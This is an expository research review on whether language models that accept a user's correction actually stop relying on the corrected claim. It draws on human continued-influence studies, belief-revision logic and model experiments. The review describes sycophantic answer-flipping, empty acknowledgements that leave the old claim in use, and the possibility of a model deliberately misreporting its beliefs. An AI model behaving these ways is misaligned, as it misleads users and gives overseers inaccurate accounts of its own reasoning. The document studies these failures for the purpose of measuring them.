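# Stated Corrections and Actual Belief Updating in Language Models

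## Acknowledging a correction and relying on the old claim

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. When a user points out a mistake, the assistant will often agree, apologise and restate the point correctly. It may still rely on the mistaken claim afterwards, so researchers have to test for that separately.

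*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with an invented exchange. A user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes this is a board meeting and writes for executives, with a strategic framing and much optimism. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a product rollout failed. The assistant accepts this and adds root causes and remedies. But the new draft still plays down the failure and leaves the operational details vague, as a memo for the board might.

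An *acknowledgement* is the assistant's statement that it accepts a correction. A model *relies* on a claim when the claim causally influences its later answers, reasoning or actions, whether or not the model mentions it. For example, the second draft of the memo can rely on the idea of a board meeting without containing the word "board".

### How a model can agree and carry on

A model's *context* is the text it receives as input when it answers, including the user's latest message, the conversation so far and any documents that the surrounding software has added. A correction in conversation adds new text to the context, but the old claim and any drafts the model based on it normally remain there word for word.

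A model's lasting knowledge is stored in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that are set during training and that an ordinary conversation doesn't change. A model that learned the wrong birthplace for a painter may therefore repeat it in a new conversation, even if it accepted a correction in an earlier one. Developers can change the weights through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Some assistants also save notes, which the software copies into the context of later conversations, and a false claim can persist in those notes too. In tests on the model MiniMax-M3, *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that corrections aimed at the stored notes prevented more later errors than retracting the claim in conversation.

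Between reading the context and producing a word, the model computes intermediate numbers called *activations*. These differ with every text, while the model's weights stay the same across conversations. Researchers can read and alter activations, which lets them look for signs of a claim that the model has stopped mentioning. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This *reasoning trace* becomes part of the context and affects the text that follows, but it may leave out some of what shaped the answer. For example, a model may write in its trace that the user is right and then produce a draft with the old structure.

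A model produces the apology and the revised memo by the same predictive procedure, but the apology is much easier to produce. After a message such as "no, that's wrong", agreement is a likely continuation, and a model can generate it after registering little more than that the user has objected. The memo takes hundreds of further choices about order, tone and detail, and each depends on a context in which the rejected draft takes up far more room than the one-line correction. The procedure doesn't guarantee that those choices will match the apology.

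Training for helpfulness can widen the gap between acknowledging a correction and acting on it. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, then adjust the model's weights to make the preferred kind more likely. A rater sees an apology at once but can easily miss an assumption left over from the old claim halfway down a memo. People also tend to like agreement. One result is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may withdraw a correct answer as well as a wrong one when a user objects, so agreement alone does not show whether a model has responded to a reason or to pressure.

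Acknowledgement and reliance can therefore vary independently, which gives four possible outcomes. The table applies them to the memo.

| | The old reading stops shaping the memo | The old reading still shapes the memo |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant accepts the correction in words** | *Acknowledged and updated*: it agrees and writes a frank postmortem | *Acknowledged only*: it agrees and writes a board paper with root causes added |
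| **The assistant does not** | *Updated without saying so*: it returns a frank postmortem without comment | *Neither*: it ignores the message or argues, and keeps writing for the board |

Someone who reads only the first sentence of each reply cannot distinguish the two outcomes in the top row and will count a silent update as a failure.

### Never true, no longer true, no longer wanted

A correction is any message or training signal indicating that a model should stop using a claim, fact, instruction or interpretation. How the model should respond depends on which of these has changed.

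Some claims were never true. If a model has named the wrong author for a novel, it should discard the name and any conclusion based only on it, such as the novel's date or nationality.

A *superseded fact* was true when someone stated it, but a newer fact has since replaced it, as when a customer moves house. The model has to keep the old fact and treat it as past, because discarding it would create a new error. It should use the new address for the next parcel, but still give the old one when asked where the customer lived last year.

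A replaced instruction or interpretation may not involve a false statement about the world. The user may have changed their mind, or the model may have misread the request. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests cases in which the user revises one requirement of a task: a value to pass to a software tool, the name of a function in a program, a condition in a database query or a number in a mathematics problem. Each revision changes the right answer in a known way, so a program can check which version the model used. The memo, where an interpretation was replaced, is harder to score because the board-meeting reading affected the tone and choice of detail rather than a single value that could be checked.

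A real case can fit more than one of these categories. For example, a legal assistant that quotes an appeal deadline from an outdated rule is using a superseded fact, but its statement to the client was already false when it was made.

### Retraction as a speech act

Philosophers call promising, ordering and asserting *speech acts*, meaning things a person does by saying something. Someone who asserts that the deadline is 30 days takes on a commitment that entitles others to act on the statement and to complain if it proves false. *Retraction* withdraws that commitment. *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher John MacFarlane's norm for retraction, which requires a speaker to retract an earlier assertion if its content is not true as assessed from the speaker's current context. ("Context" here means the situation from which the speaker now judges, not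 a model's input text.) Because the norm depends on whether the claim is true, it can apply to a speaker who still believes the claim. A speaker can also say the words of a retraction without changing their mind.

Icard and colleagues built a formal model of retraction around the appeal deadline. At step 0, a client asks the legal assistant how long there is to appeal. The assistant believes the outdated rule and answers 30 days, but the correct answer is 15. Before step 1, it learns the current rule. It may then send a *disconfirm*, a message type from a standard for communication between software agents, used to inform the receiver that something they believe, or are unsure about, is false. The assistant can send this message only if it no longer believes the claim and still thinks the client finds the claim credible. In that case, the assertion counts as retracted if the assistant sends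 the message and as not retracted if it doesn't. If the assistant still believes the claim, the assertion counts as maintained.

Their main theorem concerns the duty to retract. A rule of honesty that applies to each utterance only when it is made never requires this retraction, because the assistant was sincere when it said 30 days. Icard and colleagues therefore add a rule of persistent honesty, under which a speaker must not leave the listener believing something the speaker no longer believes. Under a moral theory that counts only consequences, the assistant must also retract the claim while the client can still meet the deadline, but not once it is too late to prevent the harm.

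Icard and colleagues take the assistant's new belief as an input to their model and leave open how it arises, whereas with a chatbot it is unclear whether the belief has changed at all. In their system, only a speaker who has stopped believing a claim has the option to retract it, so an empty retraction cannot occur. The client relies on the wrong deadline, but the assistant never does. Someone observing a language model has to start from the words of a retraction and infer what, if anything, has changed.

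*Retraction* also has a narrower use in machine learning. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses the word for a model spontaneously recognising and acknowledging its own mistake, which combines an internal event with an outward one. The paper reports that internal indicators of what a model treats as true correlate with whether it retracts. This is evidence that the two events are linked in the models tested, but finding the link required measurements inside those models, because the sentence "I was wrong" reads the same whether or not the model's belief has changed. Losing the mistaken belief would also not complete the revision, since formal standards for revising beliefs also cover the conclusions that depended on it.

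### The continued influence effect in people

Psychologists had already found a similar split in human readers, called the *continued influence effect*. People often keep using information after a correction, even when they remember the correction well.

The classic experiment, reported in *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), uses a story about a warehouse fire. 64 students read 13 short messages from the investigation in a booklet, one to a page, and were told not to turn back. Two groups read in message 5 that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. One of these groups read in message 6 that the closet had been empty, and the other read this in message 12. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty. All the students then wrote down what they remembered and, after a ten-minute distraction, answered ten factual questions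 and ten that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse a claim.

The students who read the late correction gave an average of 3.5 answers that fitted carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 4.0 for those who read the immediate correction and 1.3 for the control group. Forgetting does not explain the difference from the control group, because everyone in the late group and 90.9% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and excluding the few who did not gave the same pattern. Readers who had the correction straight away had little chance to build on the false claim beforehand, so they had probably drawn on it afterwards, knowing that it was false. Johnson and Seifert made the same comparison in their 1994 journal article, the usual reference for the effect. *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994),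 a shorter conference paper, reports that both corrected groups in that comparison drew more inferences from the misinformation than the control group did, and that the two did not differ from each other.

How much influence a false claim keeps after a correction depends on its role in the story. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added a group that read about the paint and gas and never saw a correction. This group averaged 3.88 inferences from the claim, against 3.40 for readers who saw one. A third group, which read that the same goods sat harmlessly in a shop across the street, averaged 1.13. If the gap between 3.88 and 1.13 is the claim's full influence, then (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or about 83% of it, remained after the correction. In a second experiment, readers averaged 4.14 inferences after a denial alone and 2.60 after a denial followed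 by signs of arson. A reader who stops blaming the gas cylinders needs another explanation for the explosions. Even so, the readers with the arson evidence mentioned the paint and gas almost as often as the others did.

Later work suggests the effect is less uniform. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran one of the 1994 experiments online with 78 people and found that a plain correction did reduce references to the false claim. In one experiment from *Did he or didn’t he?*, a study of how people form impressions of others, readers who saw a claim retracted drew no more inferences from it than readers who had never seen it.

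Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) provide the nearest human counterpart to the four outcomes in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* They checked whether each reader recalled the correction and whether that reader still used the claim. In their first experiment, with 365 participants, 23% to 28% of each corrected group did both, while 36% to 44% recalled the correction and never used the claim. Their second experiment compared the warehouse fire story with a new one about a van crash. Between 50% and 81% of the corrected warehouse readers recalled the correction and still used the claim, compared with 18% to 25% of the corrected van readers. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 20 people, but the difference between the stories is large, and it remained even though the stories were matched in structure.

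People can also remember a correction without believing it. In 2020 O'Rear and Radvansky had people read about a minibus accident in which the passengers first appeared to be elderly and then turned out not to be. Of the readers who remembered the correction, more than 40% did not believe it. Some apparent continued influence may therefore be ordinary doubt about which report to trust, and the percentages for the warehouse and the van cannot separate the two because they are based on recall. The psychologist Ullrich Ecker thinks doubt is only part of the explanation. He said in Scientific American's *Lingering Lies* that misinformation continues to affect people who understand, remember and believe the retraction. In the bus experiment described there, some readers who knew that the passengers were not elderly still agreed that they had struggled to get out because they were frail. *Explicit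 warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that even a detailed warning about the effect only reduced it.

Two more recent findings suggest where the old claim persists. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) gave people a news article about a fictional fraud and then a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it changed readers' opinions of the accused person's character, which it did not logically address. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) asked 435 readers about their understanding of an event before and after a retraction. Their results favour the view that people judge from a mental picture they have only partly revised over the view that they fail to recall the retraction. The memo likewise appears to add new facts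 to an old framing.

For anyone testing a language model, the most useful part of this research is its method. Asking directly about a claim is a poor way to detect reliance on it. In Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiment, 64.5% of all readers referred at least once to the paint and gas as if they had been there, but only 13.1% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Those figures include readers who never saw a correction, so the direct question failed to detect the claim's influence even when the claim hadn't been withdrawn. A good test therefore sets a task that doesn't name the old claim but whose result would change if the model still relied on it, and scores that result separately from anything the model says about having been wrong. It needs two comparisons, one in which the claim never appears and one in which it appears and is not corrected. It also needs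 many different stories, because results can differ as much as they do between the van and the warehouse.

Part of this is easier with models. Psychologists must compare different people, because someone who has read the fifth message cannot then be tested as if they had not. An experimenter can run the same model through all three versions of a task as often as the budget allows. However, the human percentages do not carry over to models, because Johnson and Seifert's students worked from memory, with the booklet closed, while a model usually has both the claim and its correction in its context.

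## What a genuine update requires

To judge whether a model has kept too much of an old claim, a tester needs a standard for how much it should have given up. Logicians and philosophers call the study of this question *belief revision*. Many of them start from the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

### The AGM postulates

AGM describes a person's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which is a set of sentences that includes everything its members logically imply. K ∗ p is the belief set after the person accepts a new claim p, and Cl(X) is the set of everything that follows from a set of sentences X. The theory has eight postulates, or conditions that a reasonable way of revising beliefs should meet, and three of them matter most for corrections.

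| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The person believes the new claim afterwards |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent unless p contradicts itself | The person doesn't end up with contradictory beliefs |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ Cl(K ∪ {p}) | The person adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new claim imply together |

The legal assistant that believed a client had 30 days to appeal might also have concluded that an appeal filed on day 20 would be in time, and that the client could wait for an expert's report before deciding. It then learns that the limit is 15 days. Success requires it to add the new limit to its beliefs. Consistency requires it to drop the 30-day limit and the conclusion about day 20, because both contradict the new limit. But the advice about the expert's report can stay, because it doesn't contradict a 15-day limit, even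 though the 30-day limit was the assistant's only reason for it. Inclusion doesn't exclude the advice either. In classical logic contradictory sentences imply every sentence, so whenever p contradicts K, the set Cl(K ∪ {p}) contains everything.

AGM permits the leftover advice because a belief set doesn't record reasons. K contains the 30-day limit and the conclusions drawn from it, but no record that the conclusions depend on the limit. Some AI programs, called reason maintenance systems, store the justification for each derived fact and withdraw the fact when its justification fails. A *genuine update* has to meet this stricter standard. After it, neither the old claim nor anything that rested only on that claim affects what the model does.

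A belief set also doesn't determine which beliefs to give up when they conflict with new information. In *Belief Revision*, a critique of AGM, Friedman and Halpern imagine someone who believes both p and q, then learns that at least one of them is false. She should give up the one she is less sure of, so two people with identical belief sets can reasonably revise them differently. The same is true of models, so a list of the claims a model endorses is not enough to predict how it should respond to a correction.

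Friedman and Halpern point out that the success postulate, which requires a person to believe the new claim after revising, makes sense only if the person has already accepted that claim. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One trial probably won't change the scientist's mind, and it doesn't have to. Friedman and Halpern sketch an alternative in which a new observation is weighed against existing beliefs and may be rejected. A user's objection is a report of this kind. A model that applied success to every user message would be perfectly sycophantic, so a fair test of updating needs a correction that the model has good reason to accept.

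### Taking a claim back without denying it

Some corrections withdraw a claim without replacing it. A user might write, "Ignore the budget figure I gave you, I was reading the wrong sheet." The model should stop relying on the figure, but it has no reason to think the figure is false, since the right sheet may show the same number. In AGM, this is *contraction*, written K ÷ p. Contraction removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it, and adds nothing. Revision by p is contraction by ¬p ("not p") followed by the addition of p: K ∗ p = Cl((K ÷ ¬p) ∪ {p}).

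The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes *recovery*, a rule for contraction (the removal of a belief), as among the most debated topics in the field. Under this rule, someone who removes a belief and later restores it regains all their original beliefs. Suppose a reader learns from a biography that a novelist had a daughter, and infers that the novelist had a child. The biography turns out to be a hoax, so the reader gives up both beliefs. The reader then learns from a parish register that the novelist did have a child. Under recovery, the reader would also go back to believing that the child was a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the hoax. A model could fail in the same way if a discredited detail came back whenever a related fact came up in conversation.

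Successive corrections raise a further problem. In *When is an example a counterexample?* (2013), Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn examine a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Alice reports that the coin in box 1 lies heads up, and Bert reports the same for box 2. Two more reliable witnesses then report tails, Carla for box 1 and Dora for box 2. Finally, Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that the coin in box 1 is heads. The listener should now believe heads in box 1 and tails in box 2, because Elmer said nothing about box 2. But under one proposed rule for repeated revision, someone who learns one thing and then something incompatible with it should end up believing what they would have believed if they had learned only the second. Elmer's report contradicts "both tails", so a listener following the rule would discard Dora's report as well as Carla's and go back to believing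 Bert's.

Pacuit and his co-authors get the intuitive answer from a probability model that treats each witness's report as a separate event, so a correction can cancel the testimony it addresses without affecting the rest. A language model likewise has to keep track of which source supports which claim, so that when a user withdraws one figure from a paragraph, it doesn't treat the whole paragraph as withdrawn.

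### A mistake or a change in the world

AGM fits situations where the facts stay the same and only beliefs about them change. In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed separate postulates for *updating*, where the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* gives the example of a database that places table 7 in office 1 and then receives an entry placing it in office 2. If the new entry is read as a revision, the old one was wrong, but if it is read as an update, the old one was right until someone moved the table.

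The two readings can lead to different conclusions about other facts. Suppose a clerk knows that exactly one of two parcels, A and B, has arrived, and then hears "A has arrived". If this describes the same moment as the earlier information, the clerk learns that B has not arrived. If it means that A came in just now, B may have been the parcel that arrived earlier, so the clerk still does not know whether B has arrived.

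Friedman and Halpern argue that what matters is whether the *sentences* are static. Adding "at time 0" to "the block is on the table" makes the sentence static, because its truth can no longer change. They show that once every sentence carries a time, Katsuno and Mendelzon's updating comes very close to AGM revision. But notes and conversations often leave out the time. A model that reads "the customer lives in Leeds" and later "the customer lives in York" has to work out whether Leeds was a typing error or a former address. A tester must therefore make clear which it was, to avoid counting a correct answer about a former address as reliance on a corrected claim.

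### A worked example

Probabilities make it possible to say how far a belief should move. The numbers below are an illustration, not data. Let C be the claim that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and let D be its consequence that an order will arrive late. The model has not yet heard anything about the supplier and gives C a probability of 0.20. The order will be late with probability 0.9 if the supplier is bankrupt and 0.1 if it isn't, so:

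P(D) = 0.9 × P(C) + 0.1 × (1 − P(C)) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(C)

With P(C) at 0.20, P(D) is 0.26.

A witness now says that the supplier is bankrupt. Suppose such testimony is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a *likelihood ratio* of 4). Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds on C by 4, from 0.25 (0.20 to 0.80) to 1, so P(C) rises from 0.20 to 0.50. P(D) also rises to 0.50.

The witness then admits to having confused the supplier with another firm. The model has lost its reason for raising C and should go back to 0.20, with D back at 0.26. It shouldn't drop C to 0, because losing one reason to believe something does not prove the opposite. (This assumes that the mix-up is no more likely if the supplier is solvent than if it is bankrupt, and that the testimony bears on the order only through the supplier.)

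| | P(C) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Never told | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Told | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Told, then testimony withdrawn: correct answer | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Told, then testimony withdrawn: a model that updates in part | 0.20 if asked | 0.40 |

The model in the last row reports the right probability for the bankruptcy but still expects a late delivery too strongly. Its *residual reliance* is the share of the claim's original influence that remains after the correction:

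(0.40 − 0.26) / (0.50 − 0.26) ≈ 0.58

Solving the equation for P(C) shows that a probability of 0.40 for D corresponds to a probability of 0.375 for the bankruptcy, almost twice the model's stated figure.

### The three-arm test

The same calculation works without knowing any of the true probabilities. A tester runs one task, which doesn't name the claim, in three versions, or *arms*: never told, told, and told and corrected. Then:

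residual reliance = (corrected − never told) / (told − never told)

Each term can be a probability the model reports or the share of runs in which it acts in a certain way. A result of 0 means the correction removed the claim's whole effect on that task, and 1 means it removed none. A model that overcorrected and treated the bankruptcy as impossible would give D a probability of 0.10 and score about −0.67. The same formula gives the 83% figure for Johnson and Seifert's human readers.

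The baseline has to match the correction. "I mixed up the firms" only withdraws support for the claim, so the corrected model should be compared with one that was never given the claim. "The supplier is solvent, I've seen the accounts" is evidence against the claim, so the comparison should be with a model that received only that statement. Suppose the statement alone would bring C down to 0.05 and D to 0.14. A corrected model that gave D 0.26 would then have a residual reliance of (0.26 − 0.14) / (0.50 − 0.14), or one third. Against the never-told baseline, it would score 0 and appear to have updated completely. The control group in Johnson and Seifert's warehouse-fire experiment provided a statement-only baseline, because it read from the start that the closet was empty.

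The measure can also be noisy because it is a ratio. If the tester estimated each probability in the bankruptcy example from 100 independent runs, the score of 0.58 would have a standard error of about 0.25, and the result would barely exclude a complete update. With 1,000 runs for each probability, the standard error falls to about 0.08. The score is even noisier when the claim hardly affects the task, because the tester is then dividing by a number close to zero.

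### When nobody knows what else should change

The bankruptcy example was easy because it specified how D depends on C. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems with *knowledge editing*, changing a particular fact a model holds without retraining the model from scratch. Several apply to any kind of correction.

A new fact often doesn't determine how other beliefs should change. If a reliable source reveals that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose. The problem is common with denials. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where the prime minister lives now. In other cases the direction of the change is clear but the amount is not. Someone who learns that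 a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should reconsider how likely it is to be venomous, and experts could reasonably disagree about the answer.

The right change also depends on what the model believed beforehand. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with Carl Hempel's raven paradox. Seeing a green apple can support "all ravens are black", because it leaves one fewer object that could be a non-black raven. How much it supports the claim depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are. A surprising response to a correction may therefore reflect unusual background beliefs rather than a failure to revise. A typical edit, such as "The Space Needle is in London", also comes with no source or evidence, so it is unclear whether the model ought to accept it.

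Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which the right answers can be calculated. They took facts about named people and things from the database Wikidata and added dependencies, so that a person's place of education, for example, made some occupations more likely. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about this world. They then edited one fact at a time and compared the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner given the same information. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but not the new occupation. It also did not treat the sentence it had just learned as true when the words "is true" followed it.

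When an edit should have changed a second answer, the model always gave the edited fact correctly but gave the second answer correctly only 1% of the time. This is a very clear case of a model learning a claim without its consequences. It is weak evidence about large models, though, because this model was tiny and had not properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edits.

The three-arm test avoids part of the difficulty because its standard is the model's own behaviour without the claim, so the tester doesn't have to know what an ideal reasoner would conclude about the late order. The test works best when a correction simply takes a claim back. Residual reliance measures only whether a correction undid what a claim did, so a model whose starting beliefs are foolish can score a perfect 0 by returning to them.

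Hase and colleagues also doubt whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model learns from the writing of many people who disagree, so it may simulate whichever speaker suits the context and have no single view. Or it may be more like a database, in which case the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues accept that training for truthful answers may give a model beliefs in some sense, but they see little in the usual training that would teach it to revise them. When a correction fails to change related answers, the cause could be the method of correction, the model's inability to stay consistent or its imitation of inconsistent text.

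Reliance is a causal notion and can be measured without settling this question. But a tester can check only a few consequences of a claim. If a model's answers and actions aren't consistent with each other, its behaviour on one consequence is weak evidence of its behaviour on others. Three recent studies bear on whether they are consistent.

### Does belief predict behaviour?

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements and calculated the model's probability that the patient had diabetes from how strongly it favoured "true" over "false" as its next word. They then revealed the remaining measurements and repeated the calculation.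 They also asked the model how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used its answers to calculate the probability it should have reached under Bayes' rule. The average squared gap between that probability and the model's actual updated probability was 0.06 for Llama, a typical error of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated probability predicted the true diagnosis less well than the first one.

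Their second experiment tested whether models bet in line with their stated probabilities. The models gave probabilities for 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then saw the market's odds and placed bets. A consistent model bets on "yes" when its own probability is above the market's and on "no" when it is below. No model did this more than 79% of the time under any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against their stated belief more than half the time. All the models except Gemma picked the right side in a simple coin-toss market, so ignorance of betting doesn't explain the inconsistency. Trust in the market's odds doesn't explain it either, because a probability that moves part of the way towards the market's is still on the same side of it.

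Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended the answers they were more confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, while Llama scored 0.59 or 0.04 depending on how the researchers measured its confidence.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set a more forgiving test. They asked models for the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then checked whether the stated probability included all the information about the patient's condition that the decision used, without assuming how the model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% risk but diagnoses only one group, and that group turns out to be ill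 more often. The model's decisions must then have used information that the 30% estimate did not include.

Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four diagnostic tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, mostly by small margins. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. A weaker test requires the model's choices to move in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one, Llama on childhood fever, failed. Yamin and colleagues note that passing such tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it reports, since a sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose.

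Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach the most favourable conclusion. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

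For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably help. In the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate. Smolin and Wilder also worded equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, a trade-off between two kinds of error, and a bet. In weaker models, the bet wording often raised the level of certainty needed to act. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison, showed almost none of this effect.

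The studies disagree partly because they count different things as incoherent. If a model puts an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it that pays 2 to 1, Pal and colleagues would score that as acting against its belief. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis gives each question its own cut-off, so the same model counts as coherent if it reliably accepts the bet once its probability passes, say, 80%. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because the strongest models' decisions remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder used one rule for every wording and tested it on wordings and subject areas it had not been fitted to.

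The age of the models probably matters more. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rose with capability, and their strongest models are well ahead of GPT-4o. In Pal and colleagues' study, by contrast, models with better-calibrated probabilities sometimes bet less consistently, but seven models are too few to establish a trend. Yamin and colleagues found that even models whose decisions largely matched their stated probabilities broke the rules for combining those probabilities. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities and still do badly on a test like the diabetes one. The two 2026 papers share an author, Bryan Wilder, and a theoretical framework, so they are not fully independent evidence.

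Further training can disturb this coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data to instil a trait for study often did, including on questions about introspection and AI safety. Some experiments implant a false fact by fine-tuning and then measure *belief depth*, or how far the fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. These experiments have to allow for the possibility that the training damaged the model's consistency in general.

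Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had written. A correction may therefore change the model's answer after one piece of reasoning but not after another, even with the same weights and prompt, and a tester who samples only one piece of reasoning will miss this.

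None of the three studies withdrew a piece of evidence after the model had used it. Pal and colleagues came closest, but they only added patient measurements, and when they challenged an answer they gave no reason to doubt it. The finding that one number can predict a strong model's answers makes it more plausible that a correction that changes the model's stated probability will also change its decisions. This has yet to be tested in conversations that still contain the old claim.

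## Conversation experiments on retraction

The most direct way to study retraction is to object to a model's answer and record what it writes next. Changed answers are easy to count but hard to interpret. The objection may have led the model to recall something or rework the problem. The model may also have agreed with the user regardless of who was right, or repeated an answer from the user's message.

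### Objecting and supplying an answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separates some of these causes by splitting the user's follow-up into a speech act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) and an optional *answer string*, a name or other short answer that may be right or wrong. Every version of a conversation starts with the same question and first answer, so only the user's message differs.

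The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions. It answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly before the user replied.

| The user's reply | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, names no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
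| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The bare objection was "I think that's wrong". It repaired 15% of the errors but spoiled 60% of the right answers, which halved the model's accuracy from about 60% to 30%. Naming the right answer repaired most errors with or without an objection, and naming a wrong one was just as disruptive in the other direction. (Most of the 15 right answers apparently lost when the user objected and named the right answer are scoring errors.)

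The pattern held across different wordings. "I think it's", followed by the right answer, corrected a wrong answer on 29.5% of all questions, while "I think you might be off" did so on 4.5%. Across seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions, an objection that included the right answer corrected between 48 and 116 errors per 200 questions, while asking again corrected between 0 and 11.

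Qwen2.5-7B corrected none of its 81 errors when asked again, so Tran tried several third messages. Asking a third time corrected one error, and only three had been corrected by the tenth turn. Letting the model abstain corrected none. It abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

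Starting a fresh chat also repaired none of the 81, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Tran had the model choose its most probable next word every time, so the same question in an empty conversation was likely to produce the same answer. Two replications with rules fixed in advance covered four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Under the planned scoring, every message without an answer string repaired fewer than 15% of persistent errors. Under an alternative scoring, one such message reached 15% on Llama-3-8B.

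When Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B switched to the right answer, they usually copied it from the user. On two of the question sets, 70% to 91% of their repaired answers repeated the user's string exactly. Mistral-7B tended to put the string in a longer sentence, which sometimes rejected it, and the automatic scoring counted some of those rejections as repairs.

### Four signals of confidence

A changed answer would be better evidence of a changed belief if the model's confidence moved with it. Tran measured four signals that researchers use for this, all on the same conversations:

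- *Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- *Sequence likelihood* is how probable the model found the words of its own answer, averaged over their number.
- The *frozen probe* is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Tran trained it to predict whether a first answer was right, then applied it unchanged to later answers.
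- *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own current answer is true or false.

The average changes for Qwen2.5-7B, all on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Signal | User asks again | User objects and names the right answer | User objects and names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
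| Frozen probe | +0.15 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 |

When the user named the right answer, the model's accuracy rose from about 60% to 85% while its stated confidence fell. Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly even before the user replied. When one first answer was right and another was wrong, stated confidence was higher for the right one only 56% of the time, compared with about 85% for each of the other signals.

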